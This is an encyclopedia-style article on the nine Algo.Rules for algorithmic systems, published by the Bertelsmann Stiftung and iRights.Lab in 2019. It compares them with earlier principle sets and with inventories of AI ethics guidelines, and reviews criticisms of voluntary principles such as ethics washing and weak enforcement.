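# The Algo.Rules and Other AI Ethics Principle Sets: Comparisons and Criticisms

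## How the nine rules grew out of earlier principle sets, 2017–2019

The Algo.Rules are nine voluntary rules for designing and overseeing algorithmic systems. An algorithmic system here includes both software that uses one or more algorithms to analyse data and draw conclusions, and the setting in which people use it. The Bertelsmann Stiftung and iRights.Lab, both German organisations, published the rules on 7 March 2019 as *Algo.Rules*. The Bertelsmann Stiftung is a non-profit foundation in Gütersloh that ran about 70 projects in 2018, in fields such as education, health and democracy, according to its press release *Impulse für die europäische Demokratie und Konzepte für digitale Zukunft* (2019). It commissioned iRights.Lab to manage the drafting. iRights.Lab describes itself on its home page, *Strategic expertise and creative know-how*, as an independent think tank working between society,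 politics and technology.

The Algo.Rules were one of many sets of ethical guidelines for AI that companies, public bodies and civil society groups published in 2018 and 2019. The European Union also set up an expert group in 2018 to write its own, as the Berlin exhibition centre Futurium recounts in *How do we get ethics factored into the coding*. The Bertelsmann Stiftung later observed that most of these texts shared values such as privacy, justice and transparency. In the preface to a study that the foundation published in July 2018, its digital policy expert Ralph Müller-Eiselt complained that each group worked in isolation and that the English-speaking world dominated the discussion. The study was meant to help a German project learn from the earlier work.

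### Three predecessors under review

Noëlle Rohde, a project manager at the foundation, wrote *Quality Criteria for Algorithmic Processes* (2018). Rohde observed that doctors have the Hippocratic Oath and German journalists have the Press Code, but no single profession makes algorithmic systems. Clients set the goals, programmers write the code, and officials or employees act on the results. She therefore proposed applying quality criteria to the process of making a system, and treating everyone who takes part as sharing responsibility. She then examined three existing principle sets to see what a German catalogue could borrow.

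One came from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists. On 12 January 2017 its US policy council issued the *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017), with seven principles:

- awareness of possible biases among everyone with a stake in a system
- access and redress for people whom a decision harms
- accountability of institutions for the decisions of algorithms they use
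- explanation of procedures and of specific decisions
- data provenance, meaning a description of how builders gathered the training data and what biases it may carry
- auditability, through records of models, data and decisions
- validation and testing, in particular for discriminatory harm

Rohde liked the breadth of this list. It covers data and appeals as well as code, and it involves policymakers and users as well as developers. The council also acknowledged that openness about data can clash with privacy and trade secrets. Rohde objected to the order of the principles, because redress, which matters only once a system is running, comes second, while testing comes last. Her more serious criticism was that the principles barely address whether a particular use of an algorithm is ethically appropriate. They are also abstract, and the council phrased them as things people "should" do. They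 neither require a company to test its software when testing would delay a product launch nor penalize it for skipping the tests.

The 23 Asilomar AI Principles came out of a 2017 conference held by the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on threats to human survival. The organisers compiled common positions on AI, participants revised the list before and during the meeting, and the final version included only principles that at least 90 percent of them supported. Five principles concern research, thirteen ethics and values, and five longer-term issues such as superintelligence. Rohde found in them the moral content that she thought the ACM's list lacked. Principle 11, for instance, requires AI systems to be compatible with human dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity. She also praised the attention to research funding and the careful distinction between two kinds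 of transparency: being able to find out why a system caused harm, and being able to audit the explanation when a system takes part in a court's decision.

Much of the Asilomar wording is vague, however. The principles call for a "constructive and healthy" exchange between researchers and policymakers without saying what would count as one. They also ask development teams to cooperate so that they do not cut corners on safety, and Rohde could not see how this would hold up against commercial interests. Her study contradicts itself on who should carry out the principles. In her analysis, she treats the lack of clear addressees as one of the document's most serious drawbacks, but in her conclusions she says it captures the range of responsible people "particularly well". The first judgement fits the text better, since most of the principles on ethics and on the long term do not mention anyone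 who should act on them.

Fairness, Accountability and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) is an annual research conference. Its Principles for Accountable Algorithms grew out of a July 2016 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany with 39 participants, most of them academics and some from Google and Microsoft. Thirteen of the participants signed the principles. The five principles are responsibility, explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness. They are based on the premise that a human is accountable for every automated decision and can never use the algorithm as an excuse.

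According to Rohde, this document stood out for its second half, a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms. The statement is a kind of impact assessment, a documented estimate of a system's likely effects on people and society. Developers write it during design, before launch and again after launch, and then publish it. Each principle comes with questions to answer and first steps to take. Under responsibility, developers work out who answers for harm to users, name a person in charge of the system's social impact, and give contact details for complaints. Under accuracy, they assess what damage errors could do, analyse how uncertainty in the inputs affects the outputs, and publish an error rate from a random sample.

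Rohde considered this the most practicable of the three, and the narrowest. The drafters wrote only for developers and product designers. They included nothing on security and deliberately left out privacy, referring readers to existing OECD principles. Of the five principles, only fairness has moral content, and Rohde argued that fairness is not enough. It requires a system to judge everyone by the same parameters, but a decision that wrongs everyone equally can meet that requirement and still be immoral.

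Rohde based her advice for a German catalogue on these findings. The catalogue should state that only humans bear responsibility, address everyone involved (including politicians, clients and, to some extent, users), and acknowledge that their interests can conflict. It should cover the whole process, from setting goals and collecting data to challenging failures. People should be able to use it to judge a system's moral quality, including its respect for human rights, as well as its technical properties. To be usable, the catalogue could contain either general, law-like text or a list of concrete steps, and Rohde suggested combining the two.

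The last part of the advice concerned enforcement. None of the three sets included a plan for becoming a binding standard, and none provided for banning a system that failed its demands. Rohde wanted a passage on implementation, perhaps with separate steps for policymakers, public institutions and developers. She also wanted the option of a categorical ban where nobody can guarantee that a system is ethically adequate. In a summary on the foundation's technology site, reframe[Tech]'s *Quality Criteria for Algorithms* (2018), she wrote that new projects, including the foundation's own "#algorules", had to begin with these gaps.

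### How the project drafted the rules

That project was already under way. According to its website, *Rules for the Design of Algorithmic Systems*, it began with an expert workshop in May 2018. Over the summer the team asked 40 experts from politics, business, civil society and academia for detailed comments. A second workshop in the autumn dealt with implementation, and at the end of the year anyone could contribute online. The team consulted this widely because a companion study of professional codes had concluded that codes work better when many people help write them. By December 2018 the draft contained the principle that nobody may use a system that people cannot control, according to reframe[Tech]'s *All I want for christmas is a quality criteria catalogue for algorithms* (2018) by Carla Hustedt, who led the foundation's work on the ethics of algorithms. The foundation had planned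 to publish the rules in autumn 2018 but presented the finished version at a press conference in March 2019.

The project's own counts of participants differ. A week after publication, Hustedt put the number at 400 in reframe[Tech]'s *Algo.Rules* (2019), while the Algo.Rules website gives almost 500 in a text from about mid-2020. The higher figure probably includes people who joined later workshops. Neither count separates experts who worked on the draft from members of the public who answered the online survey. The team consulted 40 experts, so the survey group was presumably much larger. Most of the drafters were active in Germany.

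### The nine rules, their scope and their addressees

In shortened form, the rules in *Algo.Rules* are these:

1. **Strengthen competency.** People who develop, operate or decide on a system must understand how it works and what effects it may have.
2. **Define responsibilities.** A natural or legal person must always answer for the effects of the system's use.
3. **Document goals and anticipated impact.** Those responsible must record and assess the system's objectives and expected impact before anyone uses it.
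4. **Guarantee security.** They must test its security before and during use.
5. **Provide labeling.** People who interact with the system must be able to tell that a decision or prediction comes from an algorithm.
6. **Ensure intelligibility.** People must be able to understand how the system reaches its decisions.
7. **Safeguard manageability.** People must keep control of the system for as long as it is in use.
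8. **Monitor impact.** Those responsible must review its effects regularly.
9. **Establish complaint mechanisms.** People must be able to demand an explanation of a questionable decision and file a complaint.

The rules apply only to socially relevant systems, those with a significant direct or indirect effect on people's lives or on society. They cover software that filters job applications, advises police or courts, or helps to diagnose diseases, but not car navigation or spell checkers. They apply whether a system learns from data or follows fixed rules written by a programmer. To decide whether a system is relevant, the Algo.Rules website suggests looking at who uses it, whether it makes decisions about people, what larger process it belongs to, and what consequences its decisions have. The greater a system's potential influence, the more strictly the rules should apply.

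This estimate should come before the system is designed, and the text does not assign it to an outside body. In practice, an organisation judges for itself whether the rules apply to it.

*Algo.Rules* addresses eight groups: researchers, people who collect and curate data, managers, programmers, testers, designers who decide how results appear on a screen, people who decide on a system's goals, and people who use the system in their daily work, such as a caseworker who acts on a score. Rule 2 gives this last group some protection, since an organisation may not shift responsibility onto the system, its users or the people it affects.

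### The rules against Rohde's advice

Rohde wrote before the rules existed, but her advice works well as a checklist for them. The rules match her suggestions on several points. Rule 2 puts responsibility on humans and their organisations. The eight groups of addressees are far broader than FAT/ML's developers and designers, and researchers, whom she thought most catalogues neglect, come first among them. Her first criticism of the ACM's list concerned its order, and these rules run roughly in the order in which a project would meet them, from staff training to complaints. Rule 8 also acknowledges a conflict of interests by calling for independent audits that respect business secrets. But the eight groups do not include lawmakers, even though she had faulted all three predecessors for passing over the role of politics.

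The nine headline requirements all use "must" where the ACM's council wrote "should", and some are also stricter in substance. The USACM statement holds institutions responsible for an algorithm's decisions even if nobody can explain in detail how it produced them. But under Rule 6, decision-making must always be comprehensible, and developers should check whether a simpler system could do the job without a significant loss of quality.

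On data and discrimination, however, the ACM's statement is more precise than *Algo.Rules*. The ACM's council wanted builders to examine their training data for possible biases and institutions to test routinely for discriminatory harm. *Algo.Rules* calls for documenting the data, protecting it against manipulation, and including the risk of discrimination in an impact assessment, but no rule requires a specific test for discrimination. This loss of precision matters because undetected bias was the problem that prompted the ACM's statement.

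The rules also contain few of the concrete steps that Rohde admired in FAT/ML's Social Impact Statement. Rule 3 calls for an impact assessment, repeated at regular intervals where a system or its surroundings change quickly, but provides no questions to answer or form to fill in. A manager who wanted to comply in March 2019 would have had to invent the method. The project team acknowledged this and promised practical guides, which it published from 2020 on.

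Rule 7 partly meets Rohde's call for bans. It says that people should not use a system if they cannot guarantee that they will keep control of it. The German version, also titled *Algo.Rules*, is firmer and tells them to do without it. By Rohde's account, none of the three earlier sets went so far. But she wanted bans on systems that endanger human rights or a society's moral values, and rule 7 covers only loss of control, so it allows software that does something objectionable as long as people can fully control it.

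The Algo.Rules have no enforcement mechanism, meaning no body or procedure that can detect a breach and impose a consequence. Rule 8 comes closest, but it says only that external bodies "should be able to" audit a system, and an auditor who found a breach would have no one to report it to. Complaints under rule 9 go to the organisation that uses the system. The foundation knew that enforcement was an open question. *Algo.Rules* (2019), its invitation to a briefing in Brussels on 20 March 2019, proposed discussing how European stakeholders could work towards "a more binding character" for ethical guidelines.

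### Formal criteria instead of moral norms

Rohde had called for a catalogue that judges the moral quality of algorithms. In their clearest departure from her advice, the drafters deliberately wrote formal criteria instead. These are requirements for how people build, document and oversee a system, and they leave open which outcomes are morally right. On the Algo.Rules website, the drafters argued that rules without moral norms are "to a certain degree universal", can apply in different cultures, and would provide a basis for ethical debate and for enforcing existing law.

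The computer scientist Jeanna Matthews reasons similarly in *Patterns and Anti-Patterns, Principles and Pitfalls*. She describes the ACM's seven principles as a means of enabling human oversight rather than a statement of specific ethics. If people can inspect a system, they can compare it with whichever ethical standard they hold. Matthews adds that societies differ in how they rank values such as individual and collective well-being when these conflict. Her account supports the drafters' choice but weakens their claim to originality. The project website says the Algo.Rules differ from other principle sets because they address more people than programmers and avoid moral norms. Those features distinguish them from the FAT/ML principles, but not from the ACM's statement of two years earlier.

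A hypothetical case shows the drawback of this choice. Suppose a welfare office wants software that ends as many benefit payments as possible. It can write down that goal and its expected effects, put a manager in charge, secure the software, label its decisions, explain them in plain language and keep the program simple enough to change. It can then check regularly that payments are falling, and answer complaints. The office would have largely followed the nine rules without making its goal any less harsh. The law might still stop it, because rule 8 requires operators to check that they are not violating existing legislation.

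Defenders of formal criteria can reply that the office has had to write down its goal and explain its decisions, which gives journalists, courts and voters something to object to. This is valuable in Germany, where people can invoke strong constitutional rights against a public authority. But where the law permits the practice and critics have little protection, a well-documented injustice may continue. The rules are easy to adopt in other countries, but they help least where people most need them. The ACM's later *Principles for the Responsible Design of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) goes somewhat further by starting with legitimacy and competency, so that designers need explicit authorization to build and deploy a system.

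The drafters did keep some moral content. The preamble to *Algo.Rules* states that algorithmic systems should strengthen human rights and not undermine them, although no rule requires anyone to check this. The demand that people be given explanations and a way to complain rests on a view of what institutions owe to individuals, and the project website acknowledges that the rules come from a European cultural context. Rule 3 goes furthest, because it requires impact assessments to consider discrimination and consequences for the common good. In the German version, it also requires organisations to record the "Werteabwägungen", the weighing of values against each other, behind a system's goals and use. The English version mentions only "underlying values", so a reader could miss that somebody had to choose between them.

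## Where inventories and comparative studies place the rules, 2019 onwards

By the time the Algo.Rules appeared, there were so many principle sets that researchers had begun to collect and compare them. One large collection is the *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, which the Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch launched in 2019 as a work in progress, asking readers to send in missing documents. The first batch of documents all had similar principles on transparency, non-discrimination, accountability and safety. Almost all were voluntary commitments, and only three or four mentioned any oversight or enforcement. Most consisted of declarations, such as a promise to keep data sets free of bias, and few explained how to carry them out.

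The collection quickly grew to more than 160 documents by 28 April 2020. Leonard Haas and Sebastian Gießler classified the entries for AlgorithmWatch and reported in *In the realm of paper tigers* (2020) that only ten had practical enforcement mechanisms. They found that companies, governments and civil society had contributed roughly equal shares, and that the great majority of the texts came from Europe and the United States.

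The inventory's description gives a total of 173 guidelines, but AlgorithmWatch's searchable list has 167 and marks only eight of them as binding. Binding guidelines make up about 5% of either total.

AlgorithmWatch ran the inventory without dedicated funding. It stopped accepting submissions in April 2024, after its attempts to share the upkeep with volunteers failed. The inventory was last updated in April 2020, so it shows the field at that time.

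### What the label "Recommendation" means

AlgorithmWatch sorts the guidelines in its inventory by whether the organisation that wrote them can enforce them. A *binding agreement* comes from a body that can sanction breaches. A *voluntary commitment* is a clear set of guidelines that an organisation or individual agrees to follow, with no stated consequence for breaking them. A *recommendation* is addressed to other actors, or demands measures that its author cannot carry out. The inventory leaves out legislation, which is binding by definition.

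AlgorithmWatch's inventory lists the Algo.Rules under "Germany", "2019", "civil society" and "Recommendation". The last label fits, since the publishers have no power over most of the people they address. AlgorithmWatch warns that its categories are unsuitable for judging the quality of a document's ethical positions, and they also do not measure how practical a document is.

The label also depends on who adopts the text. A hospital that adopted the nine rules as its own policy would be making a voluntary commitment. If it then appointed an ombudsperson who could question its decisions, the policy would meet AlgorithmWatch's definition of a binding agreement, even with the rules unchanged. This definition is fairly generous, because the power to question a decision is much weaker than the power to stop it, so the count of ten enforceable documents may be too high.

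Other entries show that the label is a poor guide to content. The OECD's AI principles, the draft guidelines of the European Commission's expert group and an item from the *New York Times* are also listed as Recommendations. The ACM's 2017 statement is listed as a binding agreement, although Rohde had criticized it for containing no penalties. This is probably because AlgorithmWatch's definition includes professional associations among the bodies that can sanction breaches.

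In practice, professional associations may have little influence over their members' employers. Haas and Gießler give the example of the IEEE, the world's largest association of engineers. Many engineers at Facebook, Google and Twitter belonged to it, but the companies did not implement its guidelines.

### A short text with concrete advice

The Dutch organisation Waag's *Analysis of ethical guidelines for AI systems*, by Petra Biró, instead compares ten documents by content and presentation. It sorts them into three groups: those that focus on general ethical principles, those that build on existing legal frameworks, and interactive guidelines. The Algo.Rules are in the interactive group because readers can click through them on a website. The only other document there is a tool from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, which takes users through a series of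 questions, including whether the tools they are using have been associated with biased products.

Biró notes that the Algo.Rules address everyone involved in a system's life cycle, and that their explanations are short but their recommendations concrete. By contrast, Biró finds that the OECD's recommendations offer no concrete tools for putting them into action. The Canadian government's directive on automated decision-making is more specific than the Algo.Rules, whose Rule 3 has nothing comparable to the directive's impact assessment. Officials must complete this assessment, which has set questions, before a system goes into production. Their answers assign the project to a level of social impact, and each level requires its own follow-up actions.

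Biró also writes that the rules "ensure" that responsibilities are defined and that external auditing is possible. That is too strong, since the rules are voluntary and cannot guarantee either.

### What is common and what is rare among 42 European documents

In *A Code of Digital Ethics*, Becker, Nemat and colleagues (2022) provide counts from a larger group of guidelines that includes the Algo.Rules. These counts help show which of the nine rules are unusual. They were writing a code for Merck KGaA, a German science and technology company that works in healthcare, life science and materials, and wanted to base it on existing guidelines.

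Becker and colleagues began with 32 documents from a collection at Harvard, 83 from AlgorithmWatch's inventory and two from their own web searches. They removed 15 duplicates and 60 documents from outside Europe, which left 42. These include the German version of the Algo.Rules.

The team first listed the principles that the documents named explicitly and other topics that kept recurring, which produced 15 principles and 14 further topics. They then defined each one and reread the documents for passages that expressed the same idea in other words, recording a passage only when the whole team agreed. Three of the six authors worked for Merck and the other three for a consultancy that Merck had hired, so the final choice of principles reflects what one company needed. The initial counts are less open to that objection, because they record how many documents mention each topic.

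The table pairs each of the nine rules with the closest topic in these counts. The pairings are approximate, and Becker and colleagues did not make them.

| Rule | Nearest topic | Documents that mention it, out of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strengthen competency | Education | 18 |
| 2. Define responsibilities | Responsibility | 23 |
| 3. Document goals and anticipated impact | No close match | – |
| 4. Guarantee security | Security | 21 |
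| 5. Provide labeling | Transparency | 39 |
| 6. Ensure intelligibility | Explainability | 23 |
| 7. Safeguard manageability | Controllability | 17 |
| 8. Monitor impact | Governance mechanisms | 21 |
| 9. Establish complaint mechanisms | Grievance | 5 |

Nearly all the documents call for transparency, but a document can do so without requiring automated decisions to be labelled, as rule 5 does. As an example of an explicit mention of transparency, Becker and colleagues quote the German industry association Bitkom, which wanted people to be able to see which of their personal data a company processes and how. Human control, the subject of rule 7, appears in 17 documents, or about two in five. The count does not show how many of these go as far as rule 7 and rule out systems that people cannot control.

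The complaint rule stands out most clearly, since only five of the 42 documents mention grievance, which ranks second to last among the 14 further topics. More documents may provide some route for complaints, because the count comes from the first reading and a text can cover appeals under another heading, such as accountability. Even so, most drafters evidently did not treat complaints as a separate subject. The Algo.Rules devote one of only nine rules to complaints, which puts unusual weight on what happens after a system has treated someone badly.

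None of the 20 final principles in Merck's code is named "grievance". The topic seems to have become "interactivity", a much vaguer word that could cover an ordinary feedback form as well as a formal appeal.

None of the nine Algo.Rules is devoted to beneficence, the duty to do good, which appears in 25 documents, or to bias (24), autonomy (23) or data protection (21). The drafters chose formal criteria, which explains why beneficence and autonomy have no rule of their own, but not why bias and data protection have none, since an organisation can test for bias or restrict access to data without first deciding what a good outcome would be.

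### The large international comparisons

The Algo.Rules are missing from two of the most prominent comparisons. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 documents from around the world. They checked four web pages that collect links to guidelines, searched Google for six English phrases, followed up references, and watched for new publications until 23 April 2019. One researcher tagged the relevant passages, and two researchers then grouped the tags into eleven principles.

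No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (the duty to avoid harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Jobin and colleagues concluded that agreement was emerging on these five, but found that the documents differed over what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom and what they applied to, and how to put them into practice.

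The reviewers' list includes all three principle sets that Rohde had studied but not the Algo.Rules, although the foundation had published the rules almost seven weeks before the search ended and the reviewers accepted texts in German. Vocabulary may partly explain the omission, since each of the six search phrases contained "AI" or "artificial intelligence", whereas the Algo.Rules refer to algorithmic systems.

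Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 22 major guidelines. He found them by searching Google and several academic databases, then checking AlgorithmWatch's inventory, which added three more. He recorded which of 22 issues each guideline discussed. Privacy, fairness and accountability each appeared in about 80 percent of the guidelines, while human oversight, control and auditing, taken together, appeared in 12 guidelines. Hagendorff noticed that the most common issues were those for which engineers had developed, or could develop, technical fixes, such as software that measures bias.

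Hagendorff's study also omits the Algo.Rules, and its selection criteria may explain why. Hagendorff excluded guidelines about algorithms, big data or robots rather than AI, and those that referred only to a national context. However, Hagendorff did not apply the first criterion strictly, since the 22 guidelines include FAT/ML's Principles for Accountable Algorithms. Both omissions mean that widely used figures on what AI guidelines contain exclude the Algo.Rules, but neither implies a judgement on the rules' quality.

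Complaints are not among Hagendorff's 22 issues, which fits the observation about technical fixes. A developer can build a fairness measure into software, but a complaints office needs staff who can investigate cases and have the authority to reverse decisions.

Two other comparisons looked for shared principles. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard developed the collection that Merck's team had used into *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a study that grouped the contents of 36 documents into eight themes. In *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023), Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues reviewed 200 policies and guidelines from public bodies, universities, companies and civil society, identified at least 17 recurring principles and released their data as an open database.

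The number of shared principles ranges from Fjeld's eight themes to the 17 of Corrêa and colleagues. The difference comes partly from the samples and partly from how finely the researchers divided the material. For instance, Jobin and colleagues treat explainability as part of transparency, while Becker and colleagues count the two separately.

The larger studies still provide a way to check the project's claim that a broad audience sets the Algo.Rules apart. Among the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues studied, the largest group (27) addressed several kinds of stakeholders, and only three documents were specifically for developers or designers. The Algo.Rules are more distinctive in naming the eight groups they address, since 13 of the 84 documents do not specify any audience.

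### What a count of shared principles can hide

A broad category can hide how few guidelines make a specific practical demand. Jobin and colleagues count redress, remedy and the right to challenge a decision as parts of "justice and fairness", so a guideline that sets up an appeals procedure counts the same as one that only praises diversity. They cite 68 documents for the whole category but only 14, one in six of those they reviewed, for appeal, redress or remedy. A reader who saw only the larger figure could easily believe that complaint procedures were standard.

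Documents can also use the same words for opposing positions. Many of the 84 documents call for more disclosure, but they differ on whether organisations should disclose their source code, their use of data, the limits of a system or the money invested in it. Some assign responsibility to developers, and others to institutions or the industry. They also disagree about whether people should hold an AI system accountable as they would a human. Rule 2 is clear on that question, but a count would record it only as one more mention of responsibility.

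Another problem is that a count gives every document the same weight. Hagendorff's sample ranges from Microsoft's 75-word principles to an IEEE document of more than 108,000 words. Hagendorff normally ignored isolated mentions of an issue but counted them in guidelines that contained nothing else, so a very short list could get credit for issues it barely explained.

The totals therefore reflect breadth more than usefulness. The Asilomar principles cover 12 of Hagendorff's issues in 646 words, while FAT/ML's principles cover only five. Yet Rohde had found FAT/ML's text the most practicable. The Algo.Rules would probably also have scored modestly, since they contain little about subjects such as employment, research funding or military use.

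*Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate* observes that comparative studies have focused on where guidelines agree. *An exploratory qualitative analysis of AI ethics guidelines* (2022) examines 70 documents from universities, NGOs and companies, all from 2017 to 2020. It takes a qualitative approach because earlier work had mostly been quantitative.

Merck's code shows how much a shared principle can change when an organisation adopts it. Becker and colleagues avoided lists of dos and don'ts because they wanted guidelines that would suit very different parts of the business. The company had begun testing the code on questions about sharing patient data at Syntropy, its partnership with the software company Palantir. Under "explainability", Merck commits to ensuring that people affected by an automated decision understand how the system reached it. If a system cannot be explained, however,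 Merck promises only to examine its added value carefully. Rule 6 of the Algo.Rules makes no such exception. Both texts would be counted as including explainability, but an opaque, profitable system could meet Merck's code and would break Rule 6.

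## What critics say about voluntary principles, and how far it applies to the rules

Rule 6 is worded more strictly than Merck's code, but critics of AI guidelines doubt that the wording of a voluntary text changes what companies do. They suspect companies of using ethics to avoid regulation, point out that nobody enforces the guidelines, and find them too vague to guide anyone's work.

Nearly all of this criticism concerns guidelines in general. No published critique appears to deal with the Algo.Rules alone, and most responses to them describe or recommend them. Futurium introduced them as ethical rules for the use of algorithms, and the German insurer ERGO (2021) presented them on its website as a guide to ethical practice. A worksheet for schools in Vienna, also titled *Algo.Rules*, has pupils read and summarise the nine rules in a lesson on the film *Coded Bias*. The most critical remark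 comes from the publisher, Bertelsmann Stiftung. Its paper *From principles to practice* counts the rules among a growing number of guidelines and concedes that it "remains unclear" how organisations should implement them. Readers therefore have to judge mainly from the wording of the Algo.Rules whether the general criticisms apply to them.

### Ethics washing

Ethics washing means using talk of ethics to look responsible or to ward off regulation without changing conduct. *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018) is an early criticism of the practice. A law binds a company whether or not it agrees, and courts can enforce it, whereas a company with an ethics programme chooses its own commitments and judges its own success. If politicians accept the programme as sufficient, the company has escaped regulation without giving up much. Wagner's subtitle also mentions "ethics-shopping",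 critics' term for picking the principles that restrict a company least.

DataEthics.eu's *Ethics washing is when ethics is a substitute for regulation* quotes an example from Wagner's paper. At a conference in 2018, a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company was acting. She took no responsibility for a scandal over the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis, and blamed the British government. The example illustrates the charge of ethics washing well, because she claimed that the company was ethical while refusing to answer for a specific breach of the law. But it is a critic's account of one speaker on one panel, so it cannot show how common this behaviour is.

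For *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, Taylor and Dencik (2020) interviewed activists, scholars and people in industry, and observed public discussions. They found that firms vary considerably in how they use ethics, which makes it hard to dismiss every corporate code as a facade.

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti accepts that the word "ethics" has been used to promote deregulation and self-regulation. But she warns that the backlash has produced "ethics bashing", in which critics trivialise moral philosophy by treating it as a ready-made tool or structure. Someone who sees a company's ethics board fail may conclude that ethics is useless, but they still need a moral argument to explain what the company did wrong.

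The philosopher Edward Harcourt, interim director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, argues in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (2026) that criticism of AI can become a way for people to obscure their own responsibility for the values the systems embody. The Algo.Rules largely avoid this problem because rule 2 keeps responsibility with people.

Ethical guidelines can also lead to regulation instead of replacing it. In *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Stix (2021) traces how the European Commission's expert group wrote seven requirements for trustworthy AI, on which the Commission then based the legal obligations it proposed for high-risk systems. However, Stix describes such clear effects on government policy as rare and notes that critics accused industry of having too much influence on the expert group.

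The Algo.Rules do not fit the usual pattern of ethics washing. Neither publisher was writing rules for its own products, although the foundation is a large shareholder in the media group Bertelsmann. The text also supports the law instead of offering a substitute for it, and the preamble to *Algo.Rules* demands that regulations protecting human rights remain enforceable. But it does not call for new laws, so a lobbyist could still cite the rules as proof that none are needed.

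A company could also cite the Algo.Rules without signing anything, paying a fee, submitting a report or letting anyone inspect its systems. The Algo.Rules website offers the text under a Creative Commons licence and invites people to "adopt, adapt and extend" it, so a company could publish a version without the complaint procedure and still refer to the Algo.Rules in its advertising. The drafters tried to discourage such selective use by asking readers to treat the nine rules as a unit, because the rules depend on each other. This is only a request, and it is hard to reconcile with the invitation to adapt the text.

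Following the rules would cost an organisation much more than citing them, which leaves room for ethics washing. Rule 6 requires an organisation to publish information about a system's data, models, architecture and potential effects in terms that people can easily understand. Rule 9 requires it to give detailed reasons for individual decisions. However, outsiders can check whether an organisation follows some of the rules. If a company publicly claimed to follow the Algo.Rules but provided no contact for complaints, a journalist could quickly find out.

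### Who could detect or punish a breach

The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), compared AI development with medicine, which has ethical principles similar to those in many AI guidelines. Doctors share the aim of promoting their patients' health and owe them duties. They also have a long professional history, proven methods for putting principles into practice, and legal and professional bodies that hold them to account. Mittelstadt argued that AI developers lack all of these, so their agreement on principles is weak evidence of how they will behave.

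The Bertelsmann Stiftung had examined the same problem before it published the Algo.Rules. *Developing a Professional Ethics for Algorithmists* (Filipović, Koska and Paganini, 2018), which shaped the project's open drafting process, examines professional codes in medicine, social work, journalism, public relations, advertising and engineering. It treats a code as binding to the extent that people widely recognise it and it influences what members of the profession do.

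Their account of German medicine shows how an enforceable code works. New doctors in Germany take neither the Hippocratic Oath nor its modern successor, the Declaration of Geneva. Although the public knows the oath far better, doctors are bound by the professional code of the medical chamber in their federal state, which they must join. The chamber's procedures can lead to a warning, a reprimand, a fine of up to €50,000, the loss of voting rights in the chamber or, in the worst case, a finding that the doctor is unworthy to practise. An ethics commission must also review every medical study on human subjects.

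Filipović and colleagues derived ten factors that help a professional code to succeed:

- a historical tradition
- members' personal interest in ethics
- a place in everyday debate, inside and outside the profession
- a cohesive group
- professional training
- strong institutions
- sanctions
- money
- scholarly reflection
- long-term commitment

A code does not need all ten factors, and strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Sanctions do not need to be severe, because fear of public censure is often enough if people respect the body that issues it. These conclusions are plausible, but the evidence for them is limited. The researchers mostly chose codes that were already well established and judged their success largely from documents and other indirect signs. They had no comparable set of failed codes, so they could not test whether any one factor made the difference.

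The Algo.Rules do well on some of these points. A foundation funded them, and rule 1 calls for education, training and the induction of new employees to cover a system's effects. They do badly on group cohesion. Filipović and colleagues contrast the professions with internet users, whose first code of conduct probably dates from 1995. No general code for users has become established since, partly because users are only loosely connected and face little outside pressure to protect a shared reputation. The eight groups that the Algo.Rules address have the same difficulty. A caseworker, a data collector and a chief executive share no association that could expel them. Rohde had good reasons for wanting a broad audience, but the breadth makes the rules harder to enforce.

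Detecting a breach would often depend on people inside the organisation. Employees could notice that nobody had documented a system's goals or named a responsible person. People affected by a decision could notice that there was no way to complain, but only if they knew that an algorithm was involved. An applicant rejected by an unlabelled filter has no reason to ask how the filter works, so a breach of rule 5, on labelling, can conceal breaches of rules 6 and 9.

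Outside auditors could find more, but rule 8 gives them no right of access and does not settle who decides what counts as a business secret. The task force that New York City set up in 2017 to review its automated decision systems shows why access matters. Stix recounts that critics found its final recommendations weak and partly blamed a lack of resources for surveying the systems and their context. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, argued that such groups need the power to obtain all the information their task requires.

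Any punishment would have to come from outside the rules. An organisation that adopted them as internal policy could discipline its employees, and a client that wrote them into a contract could sue its supplier. A regulator or court could act if a breach also broke the law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, companies can be fined up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover. But Filipović and colleagues warn that the law protects only a minimum. They cite Tesla's privacy policy, in which the company allowed itself extensive use of customers' data and warned those who objected that their cars might stop working. Consent to such a policy can meet a legal requirement even when the customer has little real choice.

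The foundation's own standard is harsher than Mittelstadt's. In their preface to the 2018 study, Müller-Eiselt and Rohde dismissed existing principle sets as "little more than empty claims" because they were not binding. They also regretted the lack of an ombuds agency where people could report violations. Six months later, the foundation published rules with the same gaps. The project website accurately calls them "an offer to the public", which acknowledges that they are not binding.

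Defenders of voluntary guidelines reply that guidelines do not need to contain their own means of enforcement. Manufacturers in the EU, for instance, certify many of their own products with the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets European requirements. Governments could likewise let companies declare that they follow a set of AI guidelines and hold them liable if the declaration is false. This is a sound answer to the claim that guidelines are useless in principle. However, self-certification works only if a false declaration has consequences, which the Algo.Rules lacked in 2019.

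### Whether principles change what people do

Even people willing to follow a code of ethics may not act on it. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short ethical scenarios. They told some participants to consider the ACM's code of ethics (a separate document from its 2017 statement on algorithms) and gave a control group no such instruction. The researchers observed no effect on participants' decisions.

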